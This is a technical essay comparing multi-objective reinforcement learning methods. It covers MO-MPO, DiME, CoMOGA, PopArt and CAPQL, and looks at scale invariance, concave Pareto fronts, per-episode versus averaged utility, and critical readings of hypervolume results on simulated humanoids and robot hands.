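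More generally, suppose the critic's errors are independent of the true values and have a spread of $\nu_k$. The total spread is then $\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\nu_k^2}$, and errors account for a share $\nu_k^2/(\sigma_k^2+\nu_k^2)$ of the divergence. If the true spread is 0.01 and the errors have a spread of 0.1, this share is 99 per cent. Noise also enlarges the divisor, which reduces the weight on the true advantages. If the errors are as large as the true differences, that weight falls by about 29 per cent. So if two objectives have equal limits, the one with the worse critic counts for less than the engineer intended.

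The block-pressing hand shows why this is hard to avoid. Early in training its task Q-values are nearly flat, and the temperature formula magnifies their small differences whatever the source. This helps if the differences come from the few successful presses, but if they come from the network's random starting weights, it pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction.

Lowering the limit is one remedy, but the push from noise shrinks only with the square root of the limit, so the engineer has to make the limit a hundred times smaller to make the push ten times smaller. The lower limit also applies later, when actions may really differ on the objective.

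Another remedy is to set a minimum temperature $\eta_{\min}$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues only keep each temperature above zero in MO-MPO, but an engineer could choose a higher minimum. If an objective's spread is below about $\eta_{\min}\sqrt{2\epsilon_k}$, its KL divergence then stays below its limit, and its influence shrinks with its spread, as in a weighted sum. With a minimum of 0.7, the error of 0.01 in the example would raise the probability of right only to 0.337. But the minimum is in units of reward, so anyone who rescales the reward has to rescale the minimum too, and the engineer again needs to know what size of difference is worth acting on.

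### One temperature for all states

In the earlier example of the peg near the hole, an objective gained influence in the states where its Q-values varied most. The effect grows with the square of the spread. In a state where the spread is $\sigma_k(s)$, the divergence is about $\epsilon_k\,\sigma_k(s)^2/\sigma_k^2$.

A small limit on the average KL divergence can allow a very large policy change in a rare state. Suppose wrist force depends on the action in only one state out of a hundred. The average then reaches a limit of 0.01 only when the divergence in that state is about 1. If three actions start out equally likely there, a divergence of 1 puts about 98 per cent of the probability on the gentlest one in a single improvement step, before the averaging and the trust region reduce the change.

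Rare states can also weaken an objective everywhere else. If the force spread is 100 in one state out of a hundred and 1 in the others, the overall spread is about 10. Force then has a tenth of the influence in the ordinary states that it would have without the extreme state. An engineer who cares mainly about dangerous impacts may accept this, but the size of the effect depends on how often such states appear in the replay buffer.

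Solving for a separate temperature in each state would remove the concentration, but every state would then use the full limit, even where the action makes no difference, and the noise problem would spread to all of them. Averaging over states is a reasonable compromise in this respect, because the shared temperature limits the damage from noise as long as actions make a real difference to the objective in some states.

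### Changes that the limits do not cancel

The invariance proof covers only positive rescaling. If the reward is a nonlinear function of a measurement, changing the measurement's units may not simply rescale the reward.

For example, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the robot hand's "pain" penalty for an impact force $m$ to $-m$ times a factor that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and passes one half at $m=2$. Light touches therefore incur almost no penalty. If $m$ is in newtons, the penalty for an impact of 4 newtons is about 166 times the penalty for one of half a newton. If the sensor reported tenths of a newton and nobody adjusted the formula, the readings would be 40 and 5, both above 2, and the heavier impact's penalty would be only 8 times the lighter one's. No temperature can undo this, because the ratios within the objective have changed.

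A single objective can also contain a hidden weighted sum. For example, one of the five rewards for the humanoid that imitates motion capture adds joint-angle errors to body-position errors. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would change the balance between the two, and a KL limit on the combined reward would not correct for this. KL limits remove the need to tune weights between the five rewards, but the designer still has to choose the constants inside each one.

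The proof also takes the Q-functions as given, and learning them is not scale-invariant. MO-MPO's critics share their first layer, and training minimises the sum of their squared errors. If one objective's rewards grow by a factor of 20, errors of the same relative size contribute 400 times as much to the sum. The shared layer then adapts mainly to that objective, and the other critics may become less accurate. The improved distributions change as a result, even though each temperature still keeps its distribution within the KL limit.

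Neither of MO-MPO's scale tests could reveal this problem. The three-action test used exact Q-values, and the humanoid's rescaled action penalty needed no critic.

DiME's implementation depends on scale in a different way. Its critics predict a distribution of returns over a fixed range, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues set from −150 to 150. A reward of 1 per step adds up to about 100, which fits within that range, but a reward of 20 per step would add up to about 2,000. Many actions would then have estimates near the upper limit, and the temperature would magnify whatever differences remained between them. An engineer therefore still has to know roughly how large the returns are.

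### Normalising the critic's targets

PopArt addresses the part of the problem that KL limits leave open. *Learning Values Across Many Orders of Magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) introduced it, and Hessel et al. applied it to multi-task agents in 2019. For each task, PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the critic's training targets, then subtracts $\mu$ from the targets and divides by $s$ before training the critic on them. Whenever $\mu$ and $s$ change, it adjusts the critic's last layer so that the unnormalised predictions stay the same. Otherwise, each update of the statistics would disturb what the critic had already learned.

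Dividing the advantages by $s$ as well makes the policy update insensitive to the reward's scale. This resembles the division by $\sigma_k$ above, but PopArt's $s$ includes variation between states, while $\sigma_k$ includes only variation between actions in the same state. Suppose some episodes start close to the goal and others far away, so that $s=30$, while the actions in any one state differ in expected return by about 1. PopArt then gives the objective an influence of about 1/30, while the KL limit gives it full influence.

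The better choice depends on whether the small differences are reliable. PopArt magnifies noise less in this case, but it can leave an objective with almost no influence because of variation that the agent's next action cannot affect. An engineer who values some objectives more than others could multiply the normalised advantages by weights. The engineer could also combine the methods, using PopArt to keep the critics' training losses comparable and KL limits to set each objective's influence on the policy.

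### Turning objectives into constraints

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents another scale-invariant method, the Constrained Multi-Objective Gradient Aggregator (CoMOGA). It works with gradients with respect to the policy's parameters instead of action distributions. CoMOGA sets a minimum improvement for each objective and searches for the smallest parameter change that achieves all of them.

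Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the expected return for objective $i$, $\omega_i$ the engineer's preference weight and $H$ a matrix that measures the size of a parameter change $\Delta$. CoMOGA solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}\Delta \;\ge\; \omega_i\,\rho\,\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}\quad\text{for every } i$$

The left side of each constraint is the predicted gain for objective $i$. On the right, $\rho$ is the radius of the region the policy may move within, and $\rho\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}$ is the largest gain possible there for the objective alone. A preference of 0.5 therefore sets the target at half of that gain. If the solution lies outside the region, CoMOGA shortens it. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies both sides of its constraint by that constant, so the solution stays the same.

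Suppose $H$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures parameter changes by their effect on the action probabilities, and the policy has a free parameter for each action. Then $\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}$ equals $\sigma_i$ in a one-state problem. With $\rho=\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, the largest gain is $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\sigma_i$, which is also approximately the gain for that objective from MO-MPO's improved distribution under a KL limit of $\epsilon$. Both methods therefore measure progress on each objective relative to the gain possible if that objective were optimised alone.

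CoMOGA and MO-MPO combine the objectives differently. The three-action example starts from a uniform policy, with equal preferences and a radius that matches a KL limit of 0.01. To a first approximation, CoMOGA moves to probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, whatever the scale of either reward, and both expected rewards rise by 0.033. MO-MPO's average moves only to 0.329, 0.329 and 0.343, because opposing changes cancel and leave a short step. CoMOGA lengthens the step until each objective has its required gain or the policy reaches the edge of the region.

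CoMOGA adds safety limits, such as a maximum collision rate, to the same problem as further constraints. If the current policy violates one, CoMOGA bases the next update only on the safety limits. It therefore doesn't have to learn Lagrange multipliers alongside the policy, a practice that Kim and colleagues regard as a source of instability. To handle many preferences, it computes an updated policy for each sampled preference and trains one network to imitate all of these policies.

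*Scale-Invariant Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, tested the invariance on a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers multiplied the reward for energy efficiency by 10 and by 0.1. CoMOGA found similar fronts with the original reward and both rescaled ones. A version that added the objectives together found policies clustered at one end of the front or the other, and the normalised squared distance between neighbouring policies grew more than threefold. Here the agent did learn a critic for the rescaled reward, so a factor of ten apparently did little harm to critic learning on this task.

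In the 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with several algorithms, including LP3, which extends MO-MPO to constraints. CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on both legged-robot tasks and all four navigation tasks, and it met every safety limit. It also had the largest hypervolume on three of six tasks without safety limits. The earlier version reports legged-robot hypervolumes of 49,360 for CoMOGA and 46,370 for LP3 with four legs, and 70,670 and 1,140 with two.

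These results are weaker evidence about merging rules than the gap on two-legged robots suggests. Policies that break a safety limit don't count towards the hypervolume, so the comparison also measures how well each algorithm handles constraints. The same team also implemented all the algorithms. An ablation comes closer to isolating the treatment of objectives. Replacing CoMOGA's objective constraints with a weighted sum lowered the hypervolume on the legged robots, while the policies still met the safety limits. But that change removes both the scale invariance and the protection against conflicting gradients, so the ablation cannot show which of them helped.

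Kim and colleagues criticise MO-MPO as a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to converge to even a locally Pareto-optimal policy. Their 2025 paper proves that a modified CoMOGA, with finitely many states and actions, converges to a policy that is Pareto-optimal among the policies that meet the safety limits. This policy maximises a weighted sum, but the weights come from the multipliers of the constrained problem, not directly from the engineer's preferences. The proof also needs these multipliers to converge. Kim and colleagues infer this from the shrinking step sizes, but shrinking steps are not enough on their own. The step sizes must still have an infinite sum, so the policy could keep drifting.

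Because CoMOGA doesn't let any objective get worse, even one with a preference of zero, it can fail to reach the policy an engineer wants. In the three-action example, an engineer who cares only about objective 1 would want to go right every time and earn 4. Starting from the uniform policy, that would lower objective 2 from 2.67 to 1, which the constraint forbids. With small, accurate steps, CoMOGA can at best mix right and up and earn 3.17 on objective 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may therefore cover only a narrow part of the front, and they suggest relaxing the condition on conflicting gradients.

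## Which Pareto-optimal policies each scheme can reach

Some Pareto fronts include a stretch of policies that linear scalarisation cannot reach with any weights, however the rewards are scaled.

### Fronts that curve inwards

We can plot each policy as a point, with its return on objective 1 on the horizontal axis and its return on objective 2 on the vertical axis. For fixed weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Maximising the sum means sliding this line up and to the right to the last position where it touches the set of attainable points. Changing the weights changes the slope. If the front bulges outwards, every point on it is the last point touched for some slope. If the front curves inwards (a concave front), the last point touched is always one of its ends. Rescaling a reward stretches the plot along one axis, which cannot turn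 an inward curve into an outward one.

Suppose *up* in the three-action example earned 2 on each objective instead of 3. Neither *left* nor *right* would beat it on both objectives. But with weight $w$ on objective 1 and $1-w$ on objective 2, *left* scores $4-3w$, *right* scores $1+3w$, and *up* scores 2. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 2.5, so no weights select *up*.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who cite a 1997 article by Das and Dennis for this limitation, tested DiME on a bandit whose action $a$ is any real number. One version takes its rewards from the Fonseca-Fleming function, a standard test function in multi-objective optimisation:

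$$r_1(a) = -\big(1-e^{-(a-1)^2}\big), \qquad r_2(a) = -\big(1-e^{-(a+1)^2}\big)$$

The first reward peaks at $a=1$ and the second at $a=-1$, and the actions in between trade off the two rewards. At $a=0$ both rewards are −0.632. At $a=1$ they are 0 and −0.982, which average −0.491. With equal weights, $a=1$ therefore scores higher than the compromise at $a=0$.

The exact best actions for equal weights satisfy $a=\tanh 2a$, which gives $a\approx\pm0.957$ and an average of −0.490. The equation also holds at $a=0$, but the sum has a local minimum there. A higher weight on objective 1 moves the best action from 0.957 towards 1, and a higher weight on objective 2 moves it from −0.957 towards −1. No weights select an action between −0.957 and 0.957, so a weighted sum can reach only about 2 per cent of the range of actions at each end.

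In the experiment, DiME found solutions along the whole front as its weights varied, while linear scalarisation found only the ends. A second function, Schaffer's, has rewards $-a^2$ and $-(a-2)^2$ and a front that bulges outwards. With weights $w$ on the first reward and $1-w$ on the second, the best action is $a=2(1-w)$, so each point on this front is optimal under linear scalarisation for a different $w$.

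### Random policies fill the gap

The Fonseca-Fleming front is concave only if each policy must always take the same action. A policy that chooses $a=1$ or $a=-1$ with equal probability earns an average of −0.491 on each objective, which beats the −0.632 from $a=0$. If the front includes stochastic policies, as it has so far, $a=0$ is not on it.

The same argument covers problems with many states. A policy's occupancy measure $d_\pi(s,a)$ records how often it visits each state and takes each action, with later visits discounted. As *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes, the expected return is linear in this measure:

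$$V_k^\pi = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$$

The set of attainable expected returns is convex. If we average the occupancy measures of two policies, the result is the occupancy measure of a single policy, which chooses actions in each state in proportion to their averaged frequencies. This policy's return on every objective is the average of the two original returns. The same holds for any weighted average, so every point on the line segment between two attainable returns is also attainable.

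Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. They conclude that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the attainable returns form irregular shapes. Lu and colleagues trace this belief to several works, including *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

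The proof depends on all objectives sharing the same transition probabilities. In the setting of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), each objective is the return in a different model of the environment. A policy then has a different occupancy measure in each model, and whether a weighted sum can find every Pareto-optimal policy depends on the rewards and transitions of those models.

### Ties between the extremes

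Even when some weights make a random policy optimal, a learning algorithm may not find it. In the Fonseca-Fleming problem, the coin flip between the two best actions maximises the weighted sum only if the weights are exactly equal. A weight of 0.501 on objective 1 makes one action strictly better. At exactly equal weights, every mixture of the two actions has the same weighted sum, including always choosing one of them, so the weights don't specify which mixture the engineer wants.

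Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in general. Almost all weights lead to corners of the front, where deterministic policies are optimal, while most Pareto-optimal returns lie between corners and require randomness. Their algorithm, CAPQL, rewards randomness by adding $\kappa$ times the entropy of the policy's action distribution to every objective's reward. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. Adding it makes the front curve outwards everywhere, so each set of weights has a single best return, which changes smoothly with the weights.

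Suppose only the actions $a=1$ and $a=-1$ are available and $\kappa$ is 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy chooses each action half the time. With a weight of 0.55 on objective 1, it chooses $a=1$ with probability 0.73, whereas under the plain weighted sum it would choose $a=1$ every time. But $\kappa$ is measured in units of reward, so if both rewards grow by a factor of 20 and $\kappa$ stays at 0.1, the best policy with the 0.55 weight again chooses $a=1$ almost every time.

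In tests on four simulated robots, CAPQL earned higher weighted returns than earlier algorithms that also use a weighted sum. Lu and colleagues tried values of $\kappa$ from 0.02 to 0.8 on one of the robots, a hopper. Larger values made training more stable, but 0.8 lowered the final returns. The experiments provide little evidence about reaching the whole front, because they measured average weighted returns and used only weights fairly close to equal.

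MO-MPO can converge to a policy between corners without exact weights. Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran the original three-action problem with a KL limit of 0.01 for objective 1 and limits from 0 to 0.01 for objective 2. As the second limit rose, the converged policy went from always choosing *right*, through splits between *right* and *up*, to always choosing *up*. Scalarised MPO quickly put all the probability on one action for each setting of the weights. This difference is consistent with the earlier analysis of implied weights, which change with the policy in MO-MPO, so training can bring them to the point where two actions tie. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that settling early on one action also limits exploration, making it less likely that training finds compromises in harder tasks.

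If *up* earns 2 on each objective, however, MO-MPO doesn't choose it either. With equal limits and a uniform starting policy, *up* loses probability in every round, and the policy ends up choosing *left* and *right* half the time each. Its expected return is [2.5, 2.5], which is better than *up*'s [2, 2]. MO-MPO therefore doesn't always find the compromise action on a concave stretch, because a policy that is free to mix actions may find a mixture that dominates that action.

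### Why DiME still returned the middle action

A Gaussian policy can't randomise between just two distant actions, such as $a=1$ and $a=-1$, because it has only one peak. The proof by Lu and colleagues is for policies that can be any distribution over a finite set of actions, so it doesn't apply to Gaussian policies.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also evaluate DiME's policies by executing the Gaussian's mean instead of sampling from it, which affects what the Fonseca-Fleming test measures. With equal weights and small KL limits, DiME's updates have a stable fixed point at a mean of 0 and a variance of ½. The improved distributions widen a narrower policy, because each reward rises faster towards its peak than it falls in the other direction, and they narrow a wider one. If the mean drifts towards $a=1$, objective 2 has the stronger effect on the update and moves the mean back. Scalarised MPO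 does not stay at this point, because a policy that drifts to one side and narrows has a higher weighted sum.

A DiME policy at this resting point samples actions with a standard deviation of about 0.71. These sampled actions earn an average of −0.571 on each objective, which is better than the −0.632 earned by the policy's mean action. The experiment therefore shows that DiME can produce the deterministic compromise actions that a weighted sum misses, but not that these actions are the best way to trade off expected returns.

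### Averages and single episodes

Whether the coin flip is better than $a=0$ depends on what the user cares about. Suppose the user's utility (a single number for how good an outcome is) equals the lower of the two rewards. Return-averaged utility scores a policy by averaging each reward over many episodes and then computing the utility of the averages. Per-episode utility scores it by computing the utility of each episode and then averaging those utilities.

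| Policy | Average of each reward | Return-averaged utility | Per-episode utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a=1$ | 0 and −0.982 | −0.982 | −0.982 |
| Always $a=0$ | −0.632 and −0.632 | −0.632 | −0.632 |
| Coin flip between $a=1$ and $a=-1$ | −0.491 and −0.491 | −0.491 | −0.982 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance ½ | −0.571 and −0.571 | −0.571 | −0.864 |

The coin flip has the highest return-averaged utility, but its per-episode utility is as low as that of always choosing an extreme, because each episode fully sacrifices one objective. The action $a=0$ has the highest per-episode utility in the table.

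For the robot arm's energy use, the average is usually enough, because the electricity bill adds up over all episodes. Wrist force is different. If the arm inserts the peg gently half the time and slams it in the other half, the average force may look acceptable while the violent insertions damage the wrist. An engineer who needs a compromise in every episode can't use the coin flip, and the convexity proof doesn't help, because it concerns expected returns. (If the utility is itself a weighted sum, the two ways of scoring always agree.)

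Maximising per-episode utility requires a different kind of learning algorithm. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, call this criterion expected scalarised return and derive a form of the Bellman equation, the recursion behind Q-learning, that accounts for the time and the reward collected so far. The agent needs this information because, as *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, a nonlinear utility of a sum is not the sum of the utilities. For example, an arm that has already put a lot of force on its wrist may have to move more carefully for the rest of the episode. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, redefine Pareto optimality for whole distributions of returns. They give autonomous driving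 as one example of a field where average returns are not enough.

The improvement steps of MO-MPO and DiME use expected returns and do not penalise variation between episodes, so neither algorithm maximises per-episode utility. When *up* earns 2 on each objective, the final MO-MPO policy earns [1, 4] in half its episodes and [4, 1] in the other half. A user who needs at least 2 on both would be dissatisfied in every episode. DiME gets a compromise in the Fonseca-Fleming test because Abdolmaleki and colleagues execute only the mean of its Gaussian policy.

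### The walking humanoid

Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a similar contrast on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. One objective rewards it for walking at 1 metre per second, and the other penalises large actions. Plots of individual episodes, rather than averages, showed that linear scalarisation had found only two kinds of solution. Some earned a high task reward with a high action penalty, and others had no penalty but earned no reward. DiME found solutions in between.

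Averaging over episodes can hide this split even though the evaluation uses mean actions. Each episode starts from a random body position, so a deterministic policy might walk from some positions and stay still from others. The starting position then determines the behaviour, as a coin flip would, and the average can look like a compromise that occurs in no episode.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues hypothesise that the walking task has a concave front. A more ordinary failure of training could produce the same plot. As in the block-pressing task, the policy may learn to keep still before it discovers the reward for moving. The missing compromises could then be reachable with some weights but hard to learn.

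### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure has a known Pareto front, so researchers can measure how much of it an algorithm finds. The 11-by-10 grid contains ten treasures, and an episode ends when the agent picks one up or after 200 steps. The quickest route to each treasure gives one point on the front of deterministic policies.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained scalarised MPO with 101 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Every run ended on the Pareto front, and all but three found the best policy for their weights. Together, though, the runs reached only eight of the front's ten points. MO-MPO reached all ten across 303 settings of its KL limits. It found more valuable treasures when the limit for treasure was higher relative to the limit for time.

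This is weak evidence that MO-MPO can reach more points than scalarised MPO, since MO-MPO had three times as many runs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues themselves expected scalarised MPO to find all ten points with better-chosen weights. An evenly spaced grid of weights can miss a point that is optimal for only a narrow range. For example, ignoring discounting, if going from the previous treasure to the current one adds 0.72 in value per extra step and going on to the next adds 0.70, the current treasure is the best choice only for treasure weights between 0.581 and 0.588. A grid with steps of 0.01 misses that range.

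The test probably did not include a concave front either. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used treasure values from a 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues. MO-Gymnasium, a library of test problems, labels the map with those values convex on its *Deep Sea Treasure* page. Its catalogue, *Available environments*, lists the concave version as a separate problem with values from an earlier source.

### The concave version

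Shah and Jeewa's *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares three algorithms on the concave version, but does not include MO-MPO or DiME. Two are forms of Q-learning that train one policy per set of weights. One of these picks the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values. The other uses Chebyshev scalarisation. It sets an ideal point slightly above the best known value on every objective, then picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. The third algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it learns many non-dominated solutions in a single run.

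Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) scalarisation can in principle select points on a concave front, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends it for multi-objective reinforcement learning. In the Fonseca-Fleming problem, with equal weights and an ideal point of (0, 0), the largest weighted shortfall is 0.316 at $a=0$ and 0.491 at $a=1$, so among single actions this method selects the compromise, $a=0$.

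Shah and Jeewa tested the two weighted methods with 11 weightings each, trained with each weighting for 400,000 steps, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Method | Points found (of 10) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Linear scalarisation found only the two ends of the front, as expected from its geometry. Those two points accounted for 97 per cent of the true front's hypervolume, so an algorithm can achieve a high hypervolume without finding the compromises between them.

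Chebyshev scalarisation added only one point. One likely reason is that it chose each action from the current Q-values, without counting the reward already collected in the episode. Shah and Jeewa also saw both weighted methods find solutions during training and then lose them.

Choosing randomly between the nearest and farthest treasures would again do better on average than the compromises. One treasure on this front has a discounted value of 6.78 and a discounted time penalty of 7.46. An agent that goes for the farthest treasure in about a third of its episodes and the nearest in the rest also averages 6.78, but with a time penalty of only 3.5. However, it gets either 1 or 18.61 in any single episode, so someone who needs a medium-sized treasure every time would still choose the 6.78 treasure.

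Shah and Jeewa's second problem is Four-Room, in which the agent collects three kinds of object and the shape of the Pareto front is unknown. Using 64 weightings, they found that linear scalarisation reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation. Linear scalarisation also found more solutions, although the counts are 14 and 11 in the paper's text but 12 and 9 in its results table. Pareto Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, could not handle the larger number of states and actions.

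## What the control experiments measured

The papers that introduced MO-MPO in 2020 and DiME in 2021 tested them mostly on simulated robots. Scale invariance holds only approximately in these tasks. Each training run produces one policy, so both papers compare algorithms by the sets of policies they produce, and summarise each set by its hypervolume.

### Hypervolume

Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on objective $k$, and let $z$ be a reference point that is worse than every policy on every objective. The hypervolume of a set of policies $\Pi$ is

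$$\mathrm{HV}(\Pi, z) = \mathrm{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;[z_1, J_1(\pi)]\times\dots\times[z_N, J_N(\pi)]\Big)$$

With two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between the reference point and its own pair of returns. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. For the three-action example it comes to:

| Set of policies | Measured from [0, 0] | Measured from [−10, −10] |
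|---|---|---|
| up | 9 | 169 |
| left and right | 7 | 187 |
| all three | 11 | 191 |

The choice of reference point can change which set of actions has the larger hypervolume. The action "up" alone has a larger hypervolume than the other two together when measured from the nearer point, but a smaller one from the farther point, because a distant reference point favours extreme policies. A distant point also shrinks percentage differences. Adding "up" to the other two actions raises the hypervolume by 57 per cent in the first column and by 2 per cent in the second.

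Multiplying an objective and its reference value by 20 multiplies every hypervolume by 20, so changing the units does not change the ratio between two algorithms' hypervolumes. The number of runs matters more, because an extra policy can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, and unlucky runs therefore do not offset lucky ones.

### MO-MPO against scalarised MPO

Abdolmaleki and colleagues reported these hypervolumes:

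| Task | Runs, scalarised / MO-MPO | Scalarised | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, mid-training | 100 / 100 | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Humanoid running | 100 / 100 | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Hand pressing a block, mid-training | 30 / 45 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Hand pressing a block | 30 / 45 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Hand turning a dial | 30 / 45 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Hand orienting a peg | 10 / 10 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
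| Humanoid imitating motion capture | 5 / 6 | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

At each step, the running humanoid receives a reward equal to its speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the task return can't exceed 1,000. With the reference point at [0, −10,000], the largest possible hypervolume is 10 million. Scalarised MPO reached 64 per cent of that and MO-MPO 71 per cent.

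MO-MPO's lead was much larger midway through training, when its hypervolume was three times as high. On the block-pressing task, its lead fell from 9 per cent at the midpoint to 1 per cent at the end. The main benefit on these two tasks was faster learning, which fits the earlier account that the first updates under a weighted sum go towards reducing the penalty. Judging from videos, Abdolmaleki and colleagues also thought that the MO-MPO humanoids ran more naturally.

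The final differences on the hand tasks are hard to interpret because MO-MPO had 50 per cent more runs than scalarised MPO. Both algorithms had three random seeds per setting, but MO-MPO had 15 settings and scalarised MPO had 10. If the hypervolumes include every trained policy, as the accompanying plots do, the extra runs could easily account for a gain of 1 per cent. The 7 per cent gain on the dial is harder to dismiss, but the published table gives no error bars. The humanoid comparison had equal numbers of runs, with one seed for each of its 100 settings.

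The theory predicts the tie on the peg-orienting task. The task's three objectives (touching the peg, lifting it and turning it upright) all have rewards between 0 and 1, and progress on one usually helps the others. Equal weights are therefore already a good choice, and the KL limits have no scale difference to remove.

### The loss on motion capture

The humanoid that imitates motion capture has 56 degrees of freedom and learns from about 40 minutes of recorded human movement. Its five objectives are mostly aligned. On this task, the baseline, V-MPO on a weighted sum of the objectives, had a hypervolume 13 per cent higher than MO-V-MPO's.

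Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the difference to extreme policies. Across the MO-V-MPO runs, the reward for matching joint velocities stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0121. Some V-MPO policies earned 0.006 or less and others 0.018 or more, and these were the only V-MPO policies that no MO-V-MPO policy dominated. No V-MPO policy dominated any MO-V-MPO policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider the extreme policies undesirable because they neglect or overemphasise one aspect of the movement, and they report that the humanoids trained with MO-V-MPO had less foot jitter.

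That is a reasonable view of imitation, where a user wants one good copy and has little use for a range of compromises. But it means that hypervolume was a poor measure for this task, and the evidence in MO-MPO's favour on the other tasks comes from the same measure. The difference in spread may also partly reflect the ranges of settings tested. For V-MPO, the weight on joint velocities varied from 0.1 to 5, a factor of 50. For MO-V-MPO, each limit in turn fell from 0.01 to 0.001, which by the square-root relation changes an objective's influence only about threefold.

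The two algorithms also learned from different critics. V-MPO used one value network for the combined reward, and MO-V-MPO used a separate output network for each objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for combining objectives. In MO-V-MPO's favour, its basic setting gave every objective an equal limit, whereas earlier work on such tasks had relied on heavily tuned reward weights.

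### The peg-insertion arm

The experiment on the real arm is the most practical test but provides the least data. In each episode, the arm starts from a random position within an 8-centimetre cube and has 600 steps, or 30 seconds, to insert the peg. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained three policies, one with MO-MPO (limits of 0.1 and 0.05) and two with scalarised MPO (weights of 0.95/0.05 and 0.8/0.2).

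Throughout training, the MO-MPO policy earned about as much task reward as the scalarised policy with the higher task weight, and incurred about as low a force penalty as the one with the higher force weight. Each setting was run only once, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain after retraining. Other scalarisation weights might also have done better.

The force curve should also be read carefully because the penalty adds up over an episode. A policy that ends the episode early by exceeding the safety limit can accumulate less penalty than one that works gently for 30 seconds.

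### A penalty ten times larger

The most direct test of scale invariance multiplied the running humanoid's action penalty by 10. Abdolmaleki and colleagues kept three penalty weights for scalarised MPO and three penalty limits for MO-MPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in both cases) and trained three seeds for each. The published hypervolumes with the larger penalty are 26 million for scalarised MPO and 69 million for MO-MPO. Because the reference point also moved tenfold, to −100,000, they have to be divided by 10 for a comparison with the original task:

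| Action penalty | Scalarised MPO | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Ten times larger, in original units | 2.6 million | 6.9 million |

Hypervolume fell by almost half with linear scalarisation and rose by 17 per cent with MO-MPO. Exact scale invariance would have left MO-MPO's hypervolume unchanged. The rise probably comes from random variation between runs and, to a lesser extent, from the temperatures, which all start at 1 whatever the scale of the reward.

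It also gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. With the original penalty, MO-MPO led scalarised MPO by 18 per cent, about the size of a change that should have been zero. The drop from 5.0 to 2.6 million is much larger than that. (All four figures come from nine policies each. With 100 policies the same task gave 6.4 and 7.1 million, which shows how much the number of runs matters.)

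The drop follows from how the rescaling changes the effective weights. After the rescaling, penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 are equivalent to weights of 0.09, 0.34 and 0.53 on the original penalty. The search in the main experiment covered only weights up to 0.15. Weights of about 0.0010, 0.0052 and 0.0110 would have undone the rescaling.

The experiment therefore shows that old weights stop working after a rescaling. The comparison included no search for new weights, so it does not show whether suitable ones are hard to find.

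Abdolmaleki and colleagues repeated the test for DiME in 2021, with two trade-offs and three seeds. With the original penalty, scalarised policies with a penalty weight of 0.05 earned more task reward and incurred less penalty than those with a weight of 0.01. When the penalty was multiplied by ten, the policies with a weight of 0.05 earned no task reward. DiME's policies formed the same two clusters before and after the rescaling, one for each trade-off. DiME's default settings also reduce the problem of temperatures adapting slowly, because the temperatures start at 10 and their learning rate is more than 30 times MO-MPO's default.

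On the walking and running humanoids, DiME's fronts were better than the weighted sum's and similar to MO-MPO's, though the 2021 paper reports the highest hypervolume for DiME. A single network conditioned on the trade-off found a front similar to that of the separately trained DiME policies after the same 500 million steps of experience, which strongly supports conditioning. Results varied across the five seeds because some humanoids learned to spin or run sideways.

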